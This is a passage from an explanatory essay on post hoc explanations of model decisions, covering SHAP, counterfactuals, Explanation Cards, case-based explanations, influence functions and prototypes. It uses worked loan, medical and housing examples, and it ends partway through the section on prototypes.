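Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to divide a model's output among its input features, in a method called SHAP. The calculation starts from the average output over many people. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each one with the resulting change in the expected output. That change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, so the calculation averages over every possible order.

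Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt to give each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1. One applicant scores 0.20. The average score is 0.60 overall, 0.40 among people with her income, and 0.50 among people with her debts.

| Order | Change credited to income | Change credited to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
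| Average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The two scores add up to −0.40, exactly the difference between her 0.20 and the average of 0.60. For any number of features, the score of feature *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *n* is the number of features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

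Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. These properties are good reasons to use Shapley values if the reader wants to divide the output among the features.

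The applicant can conclude that her income accounts for more of the gap between her score and the average applicant's than her debts do. She can't conclude that earning more, or owing less, would get her the loan. To see why, suppose that half of all applicants have her low income and half have a high one. In each half, a third owe £9,000, a third £4,000 and a third nothing. The lender approves scores of 0.60 or more. It might be using any of the three models below, which are shown with their scores for someone on a low income. All three give 0.80 to everyone on a high income.

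| Model | Owes £9,000 (the applicant) | Owes £4,000 | Owes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each row averages 0.40, so all three models give the same Shapley values, −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt. Under model A, the applicant must clear her debts completely. Under model B, no reduction in debt will be enough. Under model C, she should pay off £5,000 and no more, perhaps because the lender penalises people with no record of repayment. Because the debt score is an average over other people's debts, she can't tell from it which model she faces. The income score would be equally ambiguous if there were several levels of higher income.

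In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain methods, a feature's score is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. The proof assumes that the model could be any reasonably flexible function, such as a neural network. It covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second mistake in published work on clinical trials, where researchers had taken Shapley values near zero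 to mean that an entry requirement made no difference to patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case. If a reader uses SHAP scores to judge whether a model's output rises or falls with income, and she recognises every model whose output rises at least 90% of the time, then there are models whose output falls that she will mistake for rising ones at least 90% of the time. The scores might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data and used the scores to guess whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

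They advise defining the question first and then testing the model directly. The small lender could run the model twice, once with debts of £4,000 and once with debts of zero, and the applicant would learn what she wanted to know from the two results.

### When repeated runs and rival methods disagree

Computing exact Shapley values takes a very large number of runs, since 20 features have over a million possible combinations. The software therefore samples combinations and fills in the "unknown" features from a sample of other people's records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this sampling can change the explanation. Two SHAP runs on the same credit model and the same refused applicant had none of their top three features in common. One run ranked loan size, existing credit lines and loan length highest, while the other ranked savings,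 current account status and credit history highest. The model was confident in its refusal both times.

Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement between runs across several datasets and kinds of model, and they recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. An earlier study they cite got steadier results with larger samples, but larger samples make the calculation slower. Even with samples of 100 records, one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours. An applicant who receives one list can't see how much the explanations vary, but the bank could repeat the calculation and report only the features that keep coming up.

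Scores can also change with the way a bank records its data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict high earners from US census records, then rounded each person's age to the middle of a band without changing the model. Depending on the bands, the prediction changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45% to 94% of them, the prediction stayed the same while the SHAP score for age changed by more than it normally would between repeated runs. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next.

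Patel warns against treating all of this as error. Rounding someone's age changes the model's input, and SHAP gives the same result as it would for a person of the rounded age, so some change was to be expected. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. The ranking was much more reliable than the numbers in this experiment, but the credit example shows that rankings can be unreliable too.

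Different methods also disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable (1 would mean identical rankings). But many of these methods calculate different things. LIME estimates how the model's output changes for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP divides the difference between her output and the average output among the features. Both could therefore be right about the same refusal and still rank her debts differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output with the same features and baseline before interpreting a disagreement.

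The evidence on LIME and SHAP is mixed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across models and found that, for both methods, about 14% of the testable pairs failed a check on the direction of change. It concluded that both usually identify the top features correctly. But *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded both methods from its analysis after they proved highly unstable on banking and home-loan data. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Leonelli argues that post hoc explanation is inherently unstable and proposes that experts set out the structure of the reasoning before a system makes any decisions.

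### The nearest application that would succeed

A counterfactual explanation avoids some of these problems because it describes one run of the model, which the bank can check. Choosing which run to report is difficult because thousands of different changes might turn a refusal into an approval.

Wachter and colleagues proposed looking for the smallest. Let *x* be the original application, *x*′ a changed one and *y*′ the output the applicant wants. The software looks for the *x*′ that solves

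min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ [*f*(*x*′) − *y*′]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original. In practice, the software solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y*′. It repeats this search from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative suggestions.

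The distance *d* adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature normally varies:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>.

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, meaning that half of all people are within this distance of the median. If it is £2,500 for debt, paying off £5,000 counts as a distance of 2. If it is £6,000 for income, earning £15,000 more counts as 2.5. If either change would be enough for approval, the search will suggest paying off the debt. Adding up the changes in this way also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

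"Nearest" therefore depends on a choice of scale, and a different scale can give a different explanation of the same decision. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would give an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the grading scale. With the distance above, it left his grade average unchanged and produced a test score of 34.9.

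The same experiment shows that counterfactuals can reveal discrimination but can't rule it out. For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their test scores, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the test score, so a white student could not have told from hers that the network used race. If a counterfactual found in this way changes a feature, a user can infer that the feature affected the result, but a feature it leaves unchanged may have affected the result too.

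Wachter and colleagues value counterfactuals because people can use them without understanding the model's logic. They say they deliberately limit the explanation to the least information that could change the decision. The drawback is that an applicant learns the model's decision on only one other application and may need to know about many.

### Does an explanation rule anything out?

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this worry as a theorem. It starts with the set of functions that the bank's model might be, given what the reader already knows about it. For example, she may know that it is a decision tree or that its scores change smoothly. Once she learns her own score, she can rule out every function that would have given her a different one. An explanation also lets her rule out every function that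 would have produced a different explanation.

Discarding a few functions is not enough, because the rest might still treat everyone else in every conceivable way. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it reduces the *complexity* of the set that remains. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can match random noise. Pick *n* applicants at random and toss a coin for each, with heads asking for a high score and tails for a low one. Then find the function in the set whose scores best match the tosses. The average quality of that match, over many draws and tosses, is

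*R*<sub>*n*</sub> = E[max<sub>*g*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)],

where σ<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. If the remaining functions match the tosses as well as they did before the explanation, it has told the reader nothing useful about how the model treats those other applicants.

The simplest case of an informative explanation is one where the user knows that the model is a straight line. Her own score fixes one point on the line, but the line could still slope up or down, so whichever way a coin lands, some possible line will match the result. If she also learns the slope, only one line is left. It can't change to match the tosses, so the complexity of the set of possible lines falls to zero.

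Now suppose the line may have tiny ripples that are very steep but too small to noticeably affect anyone's score. The slope at her exact position then depends on where she is on a ripple. That slope is a correct fact about the model, but it gives her no information about anyone else's score. Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several types of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
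|---|---|---|
| The slope at the input, which LIME approximates | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP scores | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| A rule that usually gives the same decision | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| An ordinary counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, functions of limited steepness |
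| The true nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

For functions of limited steepness, an ordinary counterfactual has to include the new score as well as the new decision. Unlike a slope, SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour across the whole population, but apart from the overall average, an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on applications that share at least one entry with hers. A deep enough tree can treat those applications in whatever way is needed to produce her scores, and treat all other applications in any way at all. Even if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, those effects may be free to change arbitrarily between nearby values. SHAP then gives the exact effect of her present income, but she can't tell from it what effect an income £100 higher would have.

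Ordinary counterfactuals fail for a similar reason. Each one gives the user the model's decision at one more point, and a flexible function can match that decision without changing anywhere else. The true nearest counterfactual tells her more. No smaller change would have altered the decision, so she learns about a whole region around her own application. Search software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest counterfactual, because it stops at one that is reasonably close. A rule that *always* gives the same decision also covers a whole region, so it is informative even for trees of any depth.

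Günther and colleagues conclude that people can't deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is too strong if the applicant only wants to know about one application. If the bank has checked that she would pass with debts of £4,000 and everything else unchanged, she can deduce that an application with those details would pass. That may be all she needs if her debts really were £4,000 and the bank had recorded them wrongly.

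The theorem also doesn't show how likely the awkward functions are. Banks don't choose their models at random from all the functions a tree can represent, and Günther and colleagues point out that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. They reply that the reader still can't assume the model is well behaved, because the explanation doesn't show whether it is. An applicant with no access to the model has no other way to find out. The theorem also doesn't measure how much an informative explanation reveals, which could be very little.

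### Saying how far an explanation holds

An applicant can rarely submit the exact application described in her counterfactual. In their later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in the account. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her age and income will have changed by then, and she may have saved more than the bank suggested, but she assumes that none of this will hurt her chances.

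For some models, a correct counterfactual can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change, or of the same change for someone else. The paper plots the decisions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on US income data. The boundary between favourable and unfavourable predictions is ragged, with small pockets of one inside the other. One person could get a favourable prediction by working longer hours, but going beyond the suggested increase made the prediction unfavourable again. A similar person who made the same change could also get an unfavourable prediction. The refused loan applicant would face the same problem if the model in her case had a ragged boundary. Debts of £4,000 might be acceptable while £3,500 was not, or £4,000 might stop being acceptable once she had spent another year in her job.

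This is a problem for the pragmatic view if that view holds that a correct statement about one point is always enough. But the applicant only needs to know how far she can stray from the suggested application and still succeed, which is far less than understanding the whole model and every pocket in its boundary. Páez already asked for clear information about a surrogate's limits, and the theorem gives a reason to ask the same of explanations of a single decision.

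Günther and colleagues propose putting the missing information on an Explanation Card, a short text that accompanies the explanation and states which conclusions the reader may draw. For a counterfactual, the card covers the three things the woman assumed. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the original application and *x*<sub>C</sub> the counterfactual, and suppose the bank approves any application with *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

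The counterfactual is *monotone* in a feature if she would still succeed after exceeding the bank's suggestion for that feature, for example by saving $20,000 instead of $14,000. Formally, *f* stays at or above *t* however much that feature increases beyond its value in *x*<sub>C</sub>.

The counterfactual is *stable* if she can miss it slightly and still score at least *t*. Each feature must have a range that includes its value in *x*<sub>C</sub>, and *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* must hold for every application within those ranges. She could then be two years older, as long as 34 fell within the range for age.

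The explanation is *stable around the input* if the same advice works for similar people. Each feature again needs a range, this time around *x*<sub>0</sub>, so that everyone within the ranges is refused now but would succeed by making the same change:

*f*(*x*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*x* + (*x*<sub>C</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)).

Günther and colleagues proved that, among all continuous functions, either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative. Monotonicity in one feature, such as savings, is not enough on its own, because it covers only a single line of applications that are identical except for savings, and a randomly chosen applicant has no chance of being on that line. It may still be the most useful guarantee for an applicant who plans only to increase her savings.

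A sample card based on German credit records advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 German marks. It says that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided she does not also open a current account, and that her housing and other loans make no difference. It also says that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision, and that similar applicants under 26.5 would get the same advice. The counterfactual alone would have left out the odd condition about the current account, which the applicant could easily have broken and which the bank might want to investigate.

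The sample also shows where the proposal is weakest. The model behind it was a decision tree, which divides applications by ranges of feature values, so the researchers could read the ranges directly from its branches. They used the random forest only to illustrate the problem. A bank with a large neural network could test thousands of applications near the counterfactual, but finding no exceptions would not prove that there were none. The true ranges may also be tiny. The card would then at least stop the applicant from relying on the advice, but she would still not know what to do.

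Feature scores don't reliably show how a prediction would change if one feature changed. Suppose a doctor sees that age has a SHAP score of −0.22 for a patient of 43, and that older patients have higher scores for age. She may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for him if he were older. But Günther and colleagues found a patient whose predicted risk fell when they increased only his age, because a change in age can also alter the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

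Their card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age and draws two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can use the SHAP scores as a rough guide to the effect of age on patients like this one only if the lines are close together. In an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, the scores follow the prediction exactly. Few accurate models are additive for all patients, but Günther and colleagues proved that a model is approximately additive among similar patients if each feature's score depends mostly on that feature alone. They admit that this card is more technical than the one for loans, and they leave it to future user studies to test whether either card prevents mistakes.

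## How do examples explain a decision?

An example-based explanation shows other people's cases, whereas feature scores and counterfactuals describe a decision through the applicant's own entries, such as her income and debts. Many professionals already reason from examples. Doctors cite case studies to justify a treatment, and property valuers price a house from what similar houses sold for.

The best cases to show depend on the user's question. A loan officer who wonders whether a refusal makes sense may want to see the past borrowers most similar to the applicant. A regulator who wants an overview of the bank's records needs prototypes, which are typical cases, and criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. A developer looking for the source of a fault needs influential cases, which are the training cases that most affected the output. A past borrower can closely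 resemble the applicant without being typical or influential.

### Similar past cases

In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed explaining a neural network's prediction by showing the most similar cases in its training data. They intended the method for medicine, and their network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. They used the trained model to measure how similar patients were, rather than comparing the patients' records entry by entry.

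A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which produces a number called its activation. The activations in a hidden layer, between input and output, form the network's internal representation of the patient. If *h*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* for patient *x*, the distance between that patient and training patient *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is

*d*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = √(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*h*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)]²).

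The software calculates this distance for every patient in the training data and shows the doctor the closest ones. A decision tree has no activations, but cases that reach the end of the same branch count as similar.

An advantage of measuring distance inside the network is that it can guarantee nearly the same score for cases that are close enough together. In many networks, the final score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, perhaps converted afterwards to a scale from 0 to 1. Before that conversion, the scores of two cases can differ by at most ‖*w*‖ · *d*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>), where ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the weights and *d* is the distance in that layer. Two applications with nearly identical entries could still get very different scores, because they might fall on either side of a sharp cut-off.

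For a neural network, the neighbours are still a post hoc explanation, because the network doesn't use its training cases once training is over. The neighbours show which cases it handles alike, but not how it reached its output. Some simple models do decide by finding the nearest past cases and taking a vote, so for those models the neighbours are the actual grounds for the decision.

Suppose the loan officer sees the five past borrowers closest to the refused applicant, and four of them defaulted. Five borrowers are too few to show that her risk is 80%. If half of all such borrowers defaulted, a random five would still include four or more defaulters 19% of the time. The five also can't include anyone the bank turned away, because it knows the outcome only for people it lent to. The officer can more safely conclude that the model gave these five people scores close to hers, which he can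 check by looking up the scores.

Caruana and colleagues reported no trial with doctors. Twenty years later, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) reviewed 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that paired a neural network with a library of cases to explain the network's outputs. Fewer than five of the papers it examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone.

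### Similar by what measure?

Take a new applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000. The bank finds two past borrowers who resemble him. Borrower A had an income of £34,000 and debts of £10,000, and repaid. Borrower B had an income of £30,000 and debts of £13,000, and defaulted.

In pounds, B is nearer, because he differs by £3,000 and A by £4,000. But incomes usually vary more than debts, so a £1,000 difference in debt may be more unusual than the same difference in income. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out values are, is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. If the bank divides each difference by the standard deviation, A is nearer.

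| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds | 4 | 3 | B, who defaulted |
| Standard deviations | 0.4 | 0.6 | A, who repaid |

Both rows are correct and use the same model. A bank could measure in pounds and show B to the applicant if it wanted to defend a refusal, or measure in standard deviations and show him A if it wanted to defend an approval.

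Neither measure takes the model into account. Suppose the model's risk score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 less in income and by 0.03 for every £1,000 more in debt. A's score then differs from the applicant's by 0.04 and B's by 0.09, so A is the better match. If the two effects were swapped, the differences would be 0.12 and 0.03, and B would be the better match.

Researchers have therefore tried to get the weight of each feature from the model. Keane and Kenny describe how a group in South Korea did this in the late 1990s. The group set one feature to zero in every training case and averaged how much the network's output changed. This gives each feature one weight for all cases. In the mid-2000s, a group in Ireland calculated weights for the particular case they wanted to explain, much as LIME later did, and used them to search for similar cases.

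There is mixed evidence for the expectation that weights calculated for one case suit it better than weights calculated once for all cases. The Korean group got markedly better results with separate weights for each case, but they had to train a network specially for this method. In later tests that Keane and Kenny cite, LIME's case-specific weights were not appreciably better than weights calculated once for all cases.

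Even with a good measure, the nearest case may not be the most useful one to show. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) argues that software should choose cases for their value in an explanation. The Irish researchers had already tried showing a case closer to the boundary between the two decisions. Suppose a third borrower, with an income of £33,000 and debts of £8,000, defaulted. He is farther from the applicant than A is (0.5 standard deviations against 0.4), but he is a stronger argument for refusal than B because he had a higher income and lower debts than the applicant and still failed to repay. The argument assumes that a higher income and lower debts never make a borrower riskier. That seems reasonable for borrowers, but a model need not follow it, so the bank would have to check its own.

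### What an example leaves out

The loan officer shows borrower B to the applicant without saying what B is an example of. B may have the same income and type of job as the applicant, be about the same age and live in the same street. Any of these similarities could be why the model scores the two men alike.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of how examples work, which she calls exemplification, helps explain the difficulty. As Páez presents it, an example refers to some of its own properties and leaves others in the background. A worked proof in a logic textbook exemplifies a rule of inference, and the student is supposed to ignore the proof's length and the letters it uses. As an example becomes more complex, someone has to decide which features to bring out, and the right choice depends on the audience and the example's purpose.

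Textbook authors pick out the properties of an example that matter, but software that retrieves a whole customer record leaves the applicant to guess them. If he thinks the model matched him to the other customer by street, he might conclude that the bank discriminates against his neighbourhood, when the model had matched them by their debts. He could just as easily assume that debts mattered when the model had used the street.

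Páez adds that a student's understanding depends on the examples at first and becomes independent of them as she learns to apply the rule in new situations. Likewise, an officer who has learned something general from past borrowers should be able to predict the model's decision on an applicant who doesn't closely resemble any of them.

The problem is smaller when people can see the resemblance. Keane and Kenny describe a network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training images nearest to the 6 were labelled "0" but looked like sixes. Anyone looking at these images can see that they were probably mislabelled, and a list of features would add little. Resemblances are rarely as easy to see in a table of incomes, debts and dates.

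Even for images, marking which parts correspond can help. *Advancing Posthoc Casebased Explanation with Feature Highlighting* presents two algorithms that pick out several parts of a new image and link them to parts of the training images shown beside it. In a user study with ambiguous photographs, the highlighting better calibrated people's sense of whether the classification was correct. Showing the same kind of examples without highlighting didn't have this effect.

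### Adjusting an example to fit

Property valuers estimate what a house is worth from the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable. They adjust that price for each difference between the two, adding money if the house they are valuing is larger and subtracting some if it is in worse condition. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapted this practice to explain the outputs of AI models.

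Their software uses the model to calculate each adjustment. It traces a path of imaginary houses from the comparable to the target, preferably changing one attribute at a time, and tracks how the model's prediction changes along the way. Each imaginary house works like a small counterfactual. In one illustration, the target has 910 square feet of living space, and the comparable has 1,180 and sold for $600,000.

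| Step | Adjustment | Running price |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of the comparable | | $600,000 |
| Living space from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The running prices differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. A second comparable, which sold for $710,000, comes to $662,300 after adjustment. The software weights the comparables at 46% and 54% according to their similarity to the target and produces an estimate of about $620,200.

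The user can now see which differences matter and by how much, and she can object to any of the steps. The last step deserves an objection because it adds $44,800 to the price of a house for a difference of 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres. She can't tell from the table whether the fault lies in the model or in the path fitted to it. The adjustments also don't match the model's own predictions, which were $554,400 for the comparable and $504,600 for the target. Those predictions differ by $49,800, but the adjustments take off only $29,300.

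A gap of this kind can arise because the software doesn't aim only at faithfulness. It builds the path from straight segments and chooses them to minimise

*L* = λ<sub>F</sub>*L*<sub>F</sub> + λ<sub>S</sub>*L*<sub>S</sub> + λ<sub>D</sub>*L*<sub>D</sub> + λ<sub>M</sub>*L*<sub>M</sub> + λ<sub>E</sub>*L*<sub>E</sub>.

*L*<sub>F</sub> measures how far the path departs from the model's predictions. The other terms penalize things that make the path hard to read: changing too much between steps (*L*<sub>S</sub>), returning to an attribute it has already changed (*L*<sub>D</sub>), reversing direction (*L*<sub>M</sub>), and taking steps of very uneven value (*L*<sub>E</sub>). Each λ sets the weight of its term. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the weight of any readability term made the path less faithful. Páez described the same conflict between fit and simplicity for surrogate models,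 and here the designer has to settle it by choosing the five λ weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people recruited online, who estimated house prices or salaries. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation: comparables alone, comparables with a linear model fitted across them, comparables with simple linear adjustments, or comparables with traced adjustments. The number of comparables varied from one to four. For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

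Participants who saw traced adjustments made smaller errors than the others (*p* < 0.0001), measured from the midpoint of the range they gave. Their ranges were also narrower (*p* = 0.0008). The other three groups did about equally well, so simple linear adjustments brought no measurable benefit over examples alone. Errors fell when people saw two comparables instead of one, but rose again between three and four. Participants rated the kinds of explanation about equally helpful, even though only one had improved their estimates.

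The small *p*-values mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences, but they don't establish that participants understood the model better. The screen also showed an estimate calculated from the comparables, and in the researchers' separate tests on house prices, traced adjustments produced the most accurate estimates. A participant could have done well by staying close to that estimate. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant said he did roughly this with the linear adjustments, checking that each one went in a sensible direction and then following the system's price. Another became convinced after a few practice cases and stopped opening the detailed steps. To find out whether people had learned how the model works, researchers would have to hide the estimate and ask them what the model would predict for a new house.

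Five property professionals also tried the method. They liked changing one attribute at a time, as they do in their own work, but one warned that the imaginary houses have no market price, so each step may add uncertainty. A bank would face the same problem. Borrower B defaulted, but nobody knows what an imaginary borrower halfway between B and the applicant would have done, so the steps between them are evidence only about the model.

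### Cases that shaped the model

A past borrower can be very similar to the applicant and still have had almost no effect on her score, because the model would have learned the same pattern from thousands of others. To find out whether one training case mattered, a developer could delete it, train the model again and compare the scores. Doing this for 20,000 cases would mean training 20,000 models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate the results without retraining, using a technique statisticians had developed decades earlier.

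Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model does on case *z*. Let θ̂ be the parameters it settles on and *n* the number of training cases. If the developer removed training case *z*, the loss on a new case *z*<sub>new</sub> would change by approximately

(1/*n*) · ∇*L*(*z*<sub>new</sub>, θ̂)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

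The last term, ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), is the gradient of the loss on the training case, which measures how strongly that case pulls on the parameters and in which direction. The gradient is close to zero for a case that the model already fits very well, but may be large for an outlier or a mislabeled case.

*H* is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying the pull of *z* by the inverse of *H* gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move without *z*. They would move furthest in directions where moving them barely raises the loss on the other cases.

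The first gradient, ∇*L*(*z*<sub>new</sub>, θ̂), converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new case. If the total is positive, removing *z* would make the model do worse on the new case.

The simplest model shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose a bank has made ten loans, three of which defaulted, and its model predicts the average, 0.3, for everyone. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for a borrower who defaulted is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Removing that borrower should therefore change the prediction by −0.7/10 = −0.07, to 0.23. The exact answer is two defaults in nine loans, or about 0.22.

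Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the bank can't use the true outcome to calculate the model's loss on her case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, calculates the loss against the model's own answer instead. In this paper, a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in that answer. The paper also rescales each score relative to the rest of the training set, so a high score means that an example is more influential than most, although its effect may still be tiny.

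The training examples that most influence a model's decision can look very different from the input. Koh and Liang trained two image classifiers to distinguish dogs from fish, then compared how training images influenced each one's decision on a photograph of a fish, which both classified correctly. The first was a simple model, and the training images that influenced it most were those closest to the photograph pixel by pixel. Images of fish mostly helped it classify the photograph correctly, while images of dogs mostly hurt. The second used a deep neural network that had learned to recognize the distinctive markings of clownfish. Some of the training images that helped it most were photographs of dogs that looked nothing like the fish, so a search for similar images would have missed them.

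The method is most convincing as a way to trace faults. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the others, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. They couldn't find the cause by looking at the model's parameters, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they calculated how much each training patient had influenced the wrong prediction for one child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

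A developer who found this would know what to fix. The child's parents would learn that the prediction depended on four other children, which is a strong reason to distrust it. Influential cases would usually be less useful to the person affected by a decision. If a bank told the refused applicant that her score depended heavily on a loan someone else took out in 2019, she couldn't change that loan, and the bank would probably have to keep the borrower's details private.

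The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point and that removing a case changes the model only slightly. For a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of digits, its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They were also fairly accurate for a neural network that had not finished training, with a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group of cases, such as all the patients from one hospital. A regulator would often want such an estimate, since a bias against people born abroad is likely to come from many loans rather than one.

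These difficulties are worse for language models. Even with Koh and Liang's shortcuts, the calculation requires the gradient of every training example, which for a large language model means processing its entire training text again. The same fact may appear in thousands of documents. Deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would get a score near zero even if the model had learned the fact from them collectively. A low influence score is therefore poor evidence that a model learned nothing from a document. Outsiders can't do the calculation without the model's parameters and training data, and companies often keep both secret.

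### Typical cases and exceptions

A regulator can't read 100,000 loan records, and the records most similar to one applicant's won't give an overview of the whole set. A few typical cases, or prototypes, would help, but people tend to over-generalise from them. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore proposes also showing criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes don't represent well.

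Their method chooses prototypes so that the small set resembles the whole collection as closely as possible. It needs a kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*), which gives a similarity of 1 for identical cases and nearly 0 for very different ones. The difference between the *n* cases in the collection and a set *S* of *m* prototypes is their maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>) − (2/*nm*) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>) + (1/*m*²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *k*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>).

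The choice of prototypes doesn't affect the first term. Making the MMD small therefore means making the second term large, so that the prototypes resemble many cases, and the third term small, so that they don't duplicate one another. The software adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the score most. If the kernel meets certain conditions, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score.

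Suppose the bank has ten borrowers: four employees with small debts, four employees with large debts, and two self-employed people with irregular incomes. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 between borrowers in the same group and 0 between borrowers in different groups. The score of a pair of prototypes is the second term, counted as positive, minus the third.

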